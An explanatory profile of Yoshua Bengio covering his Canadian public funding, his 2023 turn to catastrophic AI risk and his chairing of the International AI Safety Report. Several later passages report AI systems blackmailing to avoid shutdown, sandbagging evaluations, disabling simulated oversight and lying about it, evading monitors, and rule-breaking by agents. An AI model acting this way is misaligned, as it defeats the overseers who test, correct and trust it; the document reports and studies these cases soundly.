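# Yoshua Bengio: his Canada CIFAR AI Chair, his turn to AI safety and Canadian public funding

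## Bengio's chair, Mila and his roles at CIFAR

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped make deep learning the standard method of artificial intelligence. Deep learning trains neural networks, programs that pass information through many layers of simple connected units, by adjusting the connections until the outputs are right. Bengio took up neural networks as a student at McGill University, where he finished his doctorate in 1991, and kept working on them through years when few funders supported them. In 1994 he and two colleagues showed why networks have trouble learning links between events far apart in a sequence. His group published a neural language model in 2003 and, a few years later, a way of training deep networks one layer at a time. In 2014 the group introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and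 a second is trained to detect them, and then a translation system with an attention mechanism that was a forerunner of the one in today's chatbots. He shared the 2018 A.M. Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

Canadian public money supported him through almost all of this, and continued to do so after 2023, when he concluded that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and turned his research towards preventing one. The Canada CIFAR AI Chair, the title now associated with this support, came late and brought much less money than some of his earlier funding.

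### CIFAR and the neural network programme

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity founded in 1982. It brings together researchers from several countries and disciplines to work on a broad question, supports them for five years at a time, pays for their meetings and gives them modest research funds. Most public research money in Canada comes from three federal granting councils, which had $3.6 billion between them in 2020–21 (sums are in Canadian dollars), about a hundred times what CIFAR had. In an evaluation of its own funding of CIFAR, the federal department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED, 2022) wrote that the councils largely pay for the salaries and equipment needed for research and tend to keep to one discipline, while CIFAR mainly pays to bring people together. Researchers usually have both kinds of funding; of the 58 CIFAR programme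 members at Canadian institutions who answered the department's survey, 51 also had council money.

In 2004 CIFAR started a programme under Hinton called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, and Bengio became a CIFAR fellow the same year. Neural networks were then out of favour, and Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* credits CIFAR with taking a risk on the people who wanted to revive them. The programme later became Learning in Machines & Brains. On his website, Bengio dates his time as co-director with LeCun from 2014, when CIFAR renewed the programme for the second time. A biography at Constellation Research lists him as co-director under the programme's old name, which suggests that he took the job before the name changed. A CIFAR director is a working fellow who shapes the programme's questions and decides with its advisers whom to invite.

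Bengio no longer co-directs CIFAR's Learning in Machines & Brains programme, although several biographies still give him that title. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind as co-directors, and Bengio as chair of the advisory committee. His CV gives 2025, the year of the programme's latest renewal, as the end of his co-directorship. The conflicting biographies appear to be outdated. CIFAR's *Yoshua Bengio* has the new title at the top and the old one in the body, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio* has only the old one.

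Bengio writes on his website that the network "funded the initial breakthrough in deep learning". Given how CIFAR works, "funded" is probably too strong, since the councils would have paid for most of a laboratory's salaries and machines. CIFAR could supply some unrestricted money and regular contact among a scattered group of researchers whom other computer scientists were ignoring. ISED asked members of all CIFAR's research programmes, including Bengio's, what would have happened without CIFAR. About a quarter replied that their research would not have occurred, and 63% that it might have gone ahead but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. These answers are consistent with CIFAR improving existing research more often than making research possible, though its true effect may well be smaller than reported because the respondents had benefited from the programmes.

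### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

By 2017 the value of neural networks was widely accepted, and the concern in Canada was that companies and foreign universities would hire away its experts. That year's federal budget created the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, with $125 million over five years, and the government chose CIFAR to run it. The money supported three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Mila in Montreal. Mila had begun in 1993 as Bengio's university laboratory, then called LISA, and had grown into an independent non-profit that brings together researchers from the Université de Montréal and McGill. The largest part of the strategy's funding, $86.5 million or 69%, was for research chairs.

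The 2021 budget extended the strategy to 2031 with another $443.8 million, but the programme was broader and a smaller share went to researchers. CIFAR received $162.2 million to attract and keep academics and $48 million for its own networks and training. Industrial clusters got $125 million and the three institutes $60 million, both to bring AI into commercial use. The rest went to computing capacity and technical standards. Another $174 million for commercialisation in 2024 brought the total to about $742 million, the figure given in *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), ISED's briefing notes for the minister.

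Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that in May 2026 CIFAR committed the last $24 million of its $162.2 million for chairs to 42 new and renewed chairs, bringing the number of holders to 143. Two weeks later the government published a new national strategy, AI for All. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) welcomed a plan for nearly 200 chairs, while McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, put the increase at roughly 70 appointments. Adding 70 to 143 gives more than 200, so presumably some of the new holders will replace people who leave.

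### How a chair works

Only the three institutes, not universities, can nominate researchers for a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. According to CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a web page from September 2018, a nominee's research must fit the nominating institute's priorities. CIFAR then approves the nomination. The strategy also had an international scientific advisory committee, though CIFAR did not say on that page whether the committee assessed individual candidates. LeCun, then Bengio's co-director, and two other members of their programme sat on the committee. These were close ties, but the field was small, and any panel competent to assess Bengio would have included people who knew him well.

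The term is five years, and holders can renew. The agreements between CIFAR and the institutes allow spending under four heads:

- graduate students
- a supplement to the holder's salary
- administrative costs
- minor hardware and equipment

ISED examined what the chairs at one institute, which it did not name, spent between January 2019 and March 2021. It found that 42% went to students and 40% to salary supplements. These figures are weak evidence about Bengio's own chair, but they show that a good part of the money can go to the professor personally, which makes sense for a programme meant to compete with industry salaries. The duties are light. Holders belong to one of the institutes, do research and train students, and they are free to deal with industry.

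Sources differ slightly on the dates of Bengio's chair. CIFAR gives 2018 for the appointment and 2023 for the renewal. On Bengio's website, he is described in the biography as holding the chair "since 2019", but the CV lists it as 2018–2023. This is probably because CIFAR announced its first 29 chairs at a meeting in Montreal in December 2018, as CIFAR (2019) reported in the strategy's annual report, and payments may have started in January. If the usual term applies, the renewal lasts until 2028.

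Only the sum for the first term is public. Bengio gives it as $1.25 million, or $250,000 a year. He gives no figure for the renewal, and CIFAR's biography of him has none for either term. The $24 million of May 2026 averages about $570,000 for each of the 42 chairs, less than half of what Bengio received for his first five years. This crude average covers both new and renewed holders, but it suggests that CIFAR treated him as a senior case.

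### What the support paid for before 2023

Bengio's CV shows how late the chair arrived. Apart from the scholarships that helped pay for his studies, he lists these posts and grants, all of them funded at least partly by the public:

| Post or grant | Years | Sum he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Canada Research Chair in Statistical Learning Algorithms | 2000–2019 | none |
| CIFAR senior fellowship | 2004 to the present | none |
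| Industrial Research Chair of the natural sciences and engineering council | 2005–2015 | none |
| Canada First Research Excellence Fund grant | 2016–2023 | $93.6 million |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair, first term | 2018–2023 | $1.25 million |

The $93.6 million grant, by Bengio's account the largest the university had ever received, was for a whole research programme with him as lead applicant, so it does not measure his own laboratory's income. Layer-by-layer training, adversarial networks and neural translation all came before the Canada CIFAR AI Chair existed. If Canadian money funded the work behind the Turing Award, it came through the older, less conspicuous awards in the upper rows of the table.

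Between 2018 and 2023, the chair helped fund a later line of Bengio's research, on why people cope with unfamiliar situations so much better than neural networks do and whether machines could use the assumptions that make this possible. His group also developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to propose many different candidates, such as molecules, each in proportion to its score. ISED presented GFlowNets to the minister as an example of what Mila produces, citing their use in finding new drugs. Both lines of research aimed to make AI more capable and were not safety research in the sense that Bengio now uses the term.

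The government was also paying for Bengio's presence in Canada. Of the 105 chairs active in March 2021, CIFAR counted 55 as recruits to Canada and 50 as people it had kept there. Bengio, in Montreal since 1993, clearly belongs to the second group. People ISED interviewed named him, Hinton and the Alberta researcher Richard Sutton among the reasons others came. Three quarters of the chair holders who answered the department's survey had considered a post abroad, so the risk of losing people was real. But Bengio already had an institute and a very large grant in Montreal, and it is hard to believe that the chair's $250,000 a year decided whether he stayed.

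The chair also did not tie him to a subject. The only restriction in CIFAR's description is that the research fit the institute's priorities, which is unlikely to have confined Bengio at Mila, which he founded and then directed. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) lists among the strengths of chair funding that five stable years allow "quick pivots (e.g., AI safety)". This point came from interviews, and the evaluation does not name anyone who had made such a pivot. When Bengio's chair came up for renewal in 2023, he was free to change his research programme without applying for a different kind of grant.

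### His view of AI risk in those years

Before 2023, Bengio's public commitments on the possible harms of AI mostly concerned its effects on society. He helped draft the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which the Université de Montréal launched in December 2018 after public consultations. Its ten principles, which include privacy, equity, democratic participation and prudence, mainly address how people and institutions use AI. The Declaration does not focus on loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. From 2019 he also co-chaired the federal Advisory Council on AI, whose task was to advise the government on building up Canada's strengths in the field.

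The change shows in his biographies. CIFAR's still describes him as "concerned about the social impact of AI" and next mentions the Declaration. Mila's has the same sentence, then adds his efforts to raise awareness of "potentially catastrophic risks" from future systems.

The strategy that paid for his chair had much the same outlook. One of its four original goals was Canadian leadership on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI, and CIFAR funded working groups on these. The goals did not mention catastrophic risks, although the advisory committee included Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. CIFAR took a formal role in safety research only later, through the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

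Bengio has since stepped down as Mila's scientific director as well, a post he held for years. The list of titles at the top of his website still includes it, but the biography below it and his Mila profile both list him as founder and scientific advisor. Neither gives a date for the change. By May 2026 the scientific director was Hugo Larochelle, who had worked with Bengio on the layer-by-layer training of deep networks almost twenty years earlier. Bengio keeps his professorship and his chair, and Mila still lists him as a core academic member with doctoral students.

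## Why Bengio changed his mind about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and took those he found as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning, the ability his own research was trying to give neural networks. Within a month or two, what it got right impressed him more than its mistakes. He described this change in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Top systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was visibly better at reasoning, although the company had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data.

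Some of the evidence also came from his own laboratory. For more than two years he had worked on a way of training large networks that he thought might provide the missing reasoning, so he had some grounds for believing that the gap could close soon. His Canada CIFAR AI Chair helped pay for his research in those years, so public money probably contributed indirectly to his alarm about AI.

Before ChatGPT, Bengio thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In June 2023, his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence. In August he gave the same range for human-level AI, with 90% confidence. He used the terms loosely, perhaps because he expects superhuman AI to follow quickly from human-level AI. The numbers are clearly a considered guess, not the output of a model.

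### From the pause letter to the Senate

On 29 March 2023 Bengio signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His name comes first among the prominent signatories listed. The reasons he gave then differ from the ones now associated with him. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he worried mainly about people using AI for political manipulation and about power concentrating in a few companies or countries. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, because distant risks are so uncertain. He had little hope that companies would pause, and said he probably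 would not have signed a year earlier.

Within two months, loss of control became the main subject of his writing. In May he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which is set out much like a proof, with definitions, hypotheses and claims. In late May he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Mannie (2023), reporting for Global News, noted how quickly public discussion had moved from a new chatbot to the end of humanity. In June Bengio published an FAQ answering 22 objections, several of which he had once believed.

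On 25 July 2023, Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He told the senators that nobody could show that any advanced system was safe against loss of control, and that superhuman AI might be only a few years away (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

Bengio had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, published in 2019, which argued that AI might pursue goals people had not intended. In the August essay he said he had understood this intellectually while "somehow looking the other way". He had not worried earlier because human-level AI seemed remote and he wanted to think of his work as good. Thinking about his grandson, then 20 months old, made it hard to put the new view aside. He rejected a BBC headline saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he said the change was painful.

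Bengio's explanation of why he had not taken AI risk more seriously has become harsher with time. In 2023 he largely attributed it to how distant the threat had seemed. By October 2026 he was describing a "trap of motivated reasoning", in which he believed whatever allowed him to continue the work he loved. The two explanations can both be true, though the harsher one appears in a letter urging other researchers to examine their own motives.

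### The argument and the objections to it

Bengio's case has changed little since 2023. It has five steps:

1. Machines can come to surpass people at most intellectual work.
2. Systems trained to reach goals tend to preserve themselves and gain power, since both help with almost any goal.
3. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system's goals are the ones people intended.
4. Competition discourages companies and countries from being careful.
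5. Precautions are therefore due even though the odds of catastrophe are uncertain.

In the May 2023 post, Bengio argues that computers could surpass people. He starts from the view that the brain is a biological machine. If it is, a computer could in principle learn as well as a person does, and it would have other advantages. For example, copies of a program can pool what each has learned faster than two people can by talking, which conveys about 39 bits a second.

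In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from July 2024, Bengio argues that the danger of an AI system depends on what it can do and what goals it has. He calls it a distraction to object, as some critics do, that AI only predicts the next word or has no true intelligence or consciousness. He also argues that a system would not need every human ability to be dangerous. If one matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it to speed up development of the abilities AI still lacked.

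LeCun's objection is more specific. He thinks that systems trained mainly on text lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them larger will not fix this. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company working on a different design. In 2023, though, he and Bengio agreed more than their public debates suggested. Bengio told the Senate that LeCun shared his estimate of a few years to a couple of decades, and that both thought reasoning was still missing. They disagree more about whether engineers will be able to control such systems once they exist.

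Bengio's answer to the "not yet" objection is that laws and treaties take years, possibly longer than the technology takes to develop. The objection has also weakened since he wrote that. Developers now routinely train models to reason step by step and to act through software tools, which he and LeCun found missing in 2023. In January 2026, LeCun's position was that today's systems do not pose catastrophic risks, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*. Bengio said much the same of the systems of 2023, but he no longer says it of current ones.

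A system cannot finish a task after someone has turned it off, so staying on is useful for nearly any task, as are more computing power and more influence over people. Researchers call such aims instrumental goals. Critics usually object that survival instincts come from evolution and a machine need not have them, or that a very intelligent AI would be kind. Bengio agrees that nobody should build in a survival instinct, but somebody might do it on purpose, or one could emerge from an innocent goal. He doubts that people could rely on bargaining with such a system, because deals hold only while neither side can be confident of defeating the other.

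In 2026 AI agents broke rules, got past restrictions and acted together towards goals that nobody had set. That September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced this behaviour to the way companies train AI models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals and trying to survive. Trial-and-error training then makes any behaviour that earned a reward more likely, including flattery if the people rating the answers like it. Bengio presented this account as a set of hypotheses, and said that by "seek" and "try" he meant only that a system behaves as if it had aims. The incidents fit the account fairly well, but they are better evidence that agents will break a rule to complete a task than that they have a lasting drive for power. Some of the most striking signs of self-preservation come from staged tests, such as one in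 which Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

**Goals nobody can guarantee.** Bengio accepts that a superhuman AI might understand what people want, but argues that understanding a wish is different from acting on it. He compares the problem to a contract, which can never cover every circumstance, so a company can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. In the 2024 essay, he supposes that people give an AI a main goal G and a safety instruction S, written in ordinary language. If G is easy to reach without breaking S, there is no problem. If it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and the search favours readings of S that permit more than people meant. A more capable AI is better at finding such readings. Lawmakers can close the loopholes companies use one after another, but people may not get many attempts with a superhuman AI.

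In the FAQ, Bengio doubts that people could simply unplug the system, since software is easy to copy and those who had come to depend on it might resist.

**Competition.** Companies do not always have an incentive to make their products safe. Bengio cites fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as cases where firms profited while others bore the harm. Developers who are uncertain about a risk can also easily persuade themselves that they will solve it in time.

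The rivalry between the United States and China is a harder case for him, because he thinks it matters which of them leads. He calls it a "tragic dilemma". He argues that a system outside human control could harm people in any country, so both governments have an interest in preventing one, and that each can pay for safety research without giving up its other AI work. He admits that a treaty would be difficult to verify, since software is easy to hide. The advanced chips needed to train the largest models come from very few suppliers, so inspectors might be able to track the chips instead, unless training becomes much cheaper.

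**Precaution.** In the FAQ Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities: that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI (A); that someone would then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal (B); that someone would give it a dangerous one by mistake (C); and that existing defences would hold (D). The approximate risk is

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

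With invented values of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 90% for D, the result is 1.8%. Lowering D to 50% raises it to 9%. Treating B and C as independent is a simplification, but the formula is useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone who expects well-behaved AIs to protect humanity from dangerous ones will set D very high. Bengio thinks some attacks would favour the attacker over the defender, and that the first system to make a large jump in ability might have no equally capable rival to restrain it.

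Other critics compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on any probability, however tiny. Bengio answers that the probability is not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. That figure reflects researchers' intuitions, and he concedes that policy cannot be based on such figures alone. To people who want AI's benefits sooner, he says it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a little later if that avoids disaster. This is persuasive when the delay is modest and the risk is large, but how long a delay would be justified depends on probabilities that, by his own account, nobody can calculate.

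### Misuse, concentrated power and present harms

AI could do great damage even while obeying its instructions perfectly. Bengio told the Senate that it could help people with little training to make weapons or spread disinformation, and he regards this as a separate danger from loss of control. A government or company with sole control of a superhuman AI could use it to dominate everyone else. He calls preventing this the coordination problem. He argues that solving it perfectly would also remove the urgency of the technical problem of keeping AI under control, since humanity could then agree not to build anything it might be unable to control.

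The remedies can conflict. Restricting powerful models to licensed organisations makes misuse harder but gives those organisations more power. Bengio proposes obliging a good share of them to work for the public benefit and putting outsiders on their boards. Releasing models for anyone to download poses a similar difficulty. In 2024 he thought open release might still do more good than harm, because it let academics study safety, but he wanted elected governments to decide when that stopped being true.

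Some people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because they say it draws attention from harms already happening. He replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of those fighting child labour, and that audits and public oversight would help with both kinds of harm. The complaint has persisted. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who heard Bengio warn of future deception and political misuse but not of the fake videos already circulating or of chatbots' effects on mental health. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism of the field in a talk called "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?"

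This seems a fair description of his emphasis but a less fair account of his views. His Senate testimony covers biased loan decisions and poor face recognition for Black people, and the first example in his September 2026 post is flattery by chatbots, which has sometimes had tragic results. He sees these as early, smaller cases of systems pursuing the wrong goal.

### Policy proposals and the Canadian bill

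Bengio proposed much stricter measures to the senators than a six-month pause. Governments would license anyone with access to very capable systems, register models trained with more than a set amount of computing, require independent audits and ban powerful systems that were not convincingly safe. He wanted AI to receive closer scrutiny than the nuclear industry does. He also proposed a treaty and a United Nations agency to set common rules, and a network of secure non-profit laboratories in several countries to develop defences against dangerous AI. Two years later, he founded a non-profit laboratory himself.

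He also offered the senators a Canadian example, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill from the government he was then advising as co-chair of the federal Advisory Council on AI. He liked that Parliament would set broad objectives and officials would fill in the details by regulation, which they could revise as the technology changed. Critics objected that this left important questions, including which systems the law would cover, to be settled after the vote.

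The government had introduced the act in June 2022, before ChatGPT, as part of Bill C-27. The original version dealt mainly with harm to individuals and biased decisions, so Bengio was endorsing its flexible approach more than any protection it already offered against catastrophe. The bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. Canada had not enacted the law Bengio had recommended to the Americans, though it continued to fund his research.

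### Optimism and alarm in 2026

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how to solve the problem. His work on Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate what is true and have no aims of its own, had made him very confident that AI could be built without hidden goals. He said the work had to succeed before other companies' systems became too powerful, and that even a safe method could serve as "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. He acknowledged that few others concerned with catastrophic risk shared his confidence.

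By September he sounded very different in an interview with the news agency AFP, which BNN Bloomberg published as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). The headline comes from a longer quotation in which he gives the companies' own view, that "this is going too fast, that we're losing control", and adds that people like him had long expected it. He called for safeguards like those on nuclear arms. He said the destruction of humanity was an extreme case, but the shutdown of a banking system would be serious enough.

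Around the start of October he briefed the UN Security Council on the recent incidents. A week later he published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He accepted that company staff have information and influence that outsiders lack, but argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes came second to releasing the next model. He rejected the claim that each company, or the United States, must win the race because its rivals would be worse. He also wrote that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. This is stricter than his position in 2024, when he wanted to weigh risks against benefits and make the probability of extinction "infinitesimal".

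Whether his advice would make AI safer depends on what the people who leave could have changed by staying, and Bengio offers little evidence on that. He also has an interest in their leaving, because his own organisation needs staff and he invited them to join efforts like it. In late November he was still giving the same warning, and CBS News used his words "We're racing towards huge dangers" in its headline.

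Bengio's optimism is mostly about whether a safe design is possible, while his alarm is mostly about companies building something dangerous before that design is ready, which is roughly what he said in January. The two are harder to reconcile in his October letter. He wrote that he had "never been more confident that we are on a path" to AI under human control, but also that no company or country was prepared to build AI safely and that he did not expect enough regulation in time. If all of that is right, his confidence can apply only to his own project, and that path still depends on companies slowing down or adopting the project's results.

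## Chairing the International AI Safety Report, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023, Bengio has also led the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. His own opinions are supposed to carry no special weight in it. Britain commissioned the report, appointed him and has paid for the writing. Canada's part has been much smaller than one might expect given that Bengio is based in Montreal.

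### Who commissioned it and who pays

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments represented there, including those of Canada, China and the United States, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most capable AI models. Britain chose Bengio to chair it and promised to provide the secretariat, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). He was to summarise existing research without recommending policy.

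The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) calls his position a "direct Ministerial Appointment". It has hired Mila twice to get the report written, both times without competition. The first contract, for £200,000, covered the interim and first full reports and appears in DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The second, for £720,000, covered the second report and ran to the end of March 2026. Together they are worth roughly C$1.7 million.

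Under the second contract, Mila finds and pays the writers, editors and designers. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) justified choosing Mila on the grounds that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that only hiring them through his own organisation would ensure this. That is a practical reason, but it means Mila got the work because its founder was the chair. Neither notice gives a fee for Bengio.

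Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, hosts the secretariat. For the 2026 edition it supplied nine of the staff, and Mila supplied five.

Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, to the report's advisory panel. It also helps to fund Bengio's chair and Mila, so it has probably subsidised some of his time on the report. There is no sign of a direct federal payment. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes the work of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which has $50 million over five years. It mentions a $1 million research partnership between CAISI and its British counterpart, but not the report. That omission doesn't prove that Canada paid nothing, but the British contracts and the British Crown's copyright show that the report is a British project.

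### How an edition is made

Bengio picks the writers and a group of senior advisers. For the 2026 edition he had more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers had to consider the comments but did not have to accept them.

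The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final say on scope, choice of writers and wording. He and the secretariat must try to get the panel to agree. If they fail, he decides, and members who still object can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a section headed "Differing views". The 2026 edition has no such section and mostly describes disagreements among experts in the main text.

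Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes the project as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas the governments behind Bengio's panel can only advise. This lets his team finish an edition much faster, but also makes it easier for a government to disown a result it dislikes.

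The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that neither industry nor government influenced the content. This seems right if it means that neither could dictate the wording. But a British minister appointed the chair, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the 2026 draft.

The International AI Safety Report can assess how well a safeguard works, but it cannot advise governments to require that safeguard. Bengio's calls for licences and treaties are therefore his own views.

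### The editions and their findings

| Edition | Date | Experts | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 or 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second key update | November 2025 | over 100 | over 30 countries and organisations |
| Second report | February 2026 | over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

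Mila counted 96 experts for the first full report and the UK government 100, probably a rounded figure.

Bengio's interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), describes rapid progress in AI and uncertainty about its future. Five years earlier, the best language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, but by 2024 some could hold long conversations and write short programs. Some contributors thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They agreed that every technical method for reducing the risks had limits. For example, methods of explaining why a model gave a particular answer were still very poor.

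The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had more evidence on weapons. In tests of planning how to produce biological weapons, an AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of the risk from low to medium. Bengio added a late note about o3, an OpenAI model whose strong test results came out after the writers had finished.

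The team published two short updates in the year between reports. The first, in October 2025, covered advances in models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The second, which the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, covered technical safeguards.

The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), described AI systems achieving gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In one competition, an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But leading systems still had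 trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from simple errors in long tasks.

The 2026 findings on testing matter most for Bengio's argument. Models had become more likely to recognise a test and to find loopholes in it. In one evaluation, researchers told OpenAI's o3 that high scores on a test of dangerous abilities might lead to the removal of those abilities. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the exercise was a check for deliberate underperformance. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when given information that high scores would restrict their release.

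When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. The situations were staged, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a developer may not discover a dangerous ability until people are using the model.

Safeguards had improved since 2024, but the tests meant to show whether they were needed had become less reliable. Users found it harder to get harmful answers out of models, though rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps still sometimes worked. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, most without being legally required to. Several released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.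 Training against evasive behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it, and sometimes produced models that were better at getting past the monitor.

### The evidence dilemma

New models appear faster than researchers can collect evidence about their effects, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench rules that are ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

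An AI model may, for example, explain the laboratory work behind biological weapons as well as an expert does, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle getting the materials would still be for a novice. Strict controls might burden legitimate scientists unnecessarily, but the most conclusive evidence that the controls were needed would be an attack.

The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the risks with the thinnest evidence and lists what nobody yet knows. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlights "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a given level of ability. This would let people argue about the threshold before there is an emergency. The commitments work only if tests can detect that a model has crossed the threshold, and the same edition gives good reasons to doubt that tests always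 will.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the panel described the problem differently in July 2026, saying that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This description leaves out the drawbacks of acting too soon and is closer to Bengio's own case for precaution.

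### Where the chair and the text part

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report expresses noticeably less alarm about loss of control than Bengio, its chair, does. It states, "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks," and adds that the relevant abilities are improving. It reports that some experts find such scenarios implausible and that others take human extinction seriously, but gives no probability of its own. It also says it is unclear whether the misbehaviour seen so far foreshadows anything worse.

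*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, is more alarmed in tone than this edition. Bengio told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had "no convincing technical solutions" to the catastrophic risks they admitted. The incidents of the intervening summer explain some of the difference, but they can't explain all of it, because he had already expressed more alarm in his 2023 Senate testimony than appears in this edition.

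Bengio had the final say over the text, so its caution suggests that he did not use his position to impose his own view. He also included people who doubt that view. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was a senior adviser, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor was a writer. Both argue that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly.

### Reception

CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) named the report as the initial roadmap for the research programme that CIFAR runs for CAISI, which had $27 million in federal money. Nicholas Papernot, the programme's co-director, told The Logic that it would try to answer some of the report's questions. A British-funded review therefore helped set priorities for Canadian research money, though its influence may have been loose. Two of the programme's larger projects, launched in November 2025, deal with AI-generated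 material in the courts and bias against dialects, topics far from loss of control.

Westminster Brief recorded that a member of the House of Lords cited the second report on the day it came out, while pressing the British government to set up a new body. This shows that politicians know the report, but is weak evidence that it has changed any law.

The 2026 edition drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and keeps to risks that arise with the most capable models. This leaves it open to the complaint about present harms that Bengio has faced personally. The stated reasons for the narrower scope are that a careful review is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and that the UN panel covers the broader effects. The edition still covers fraud, sexual deepfakes and job losses, so it is far from being only about the future.

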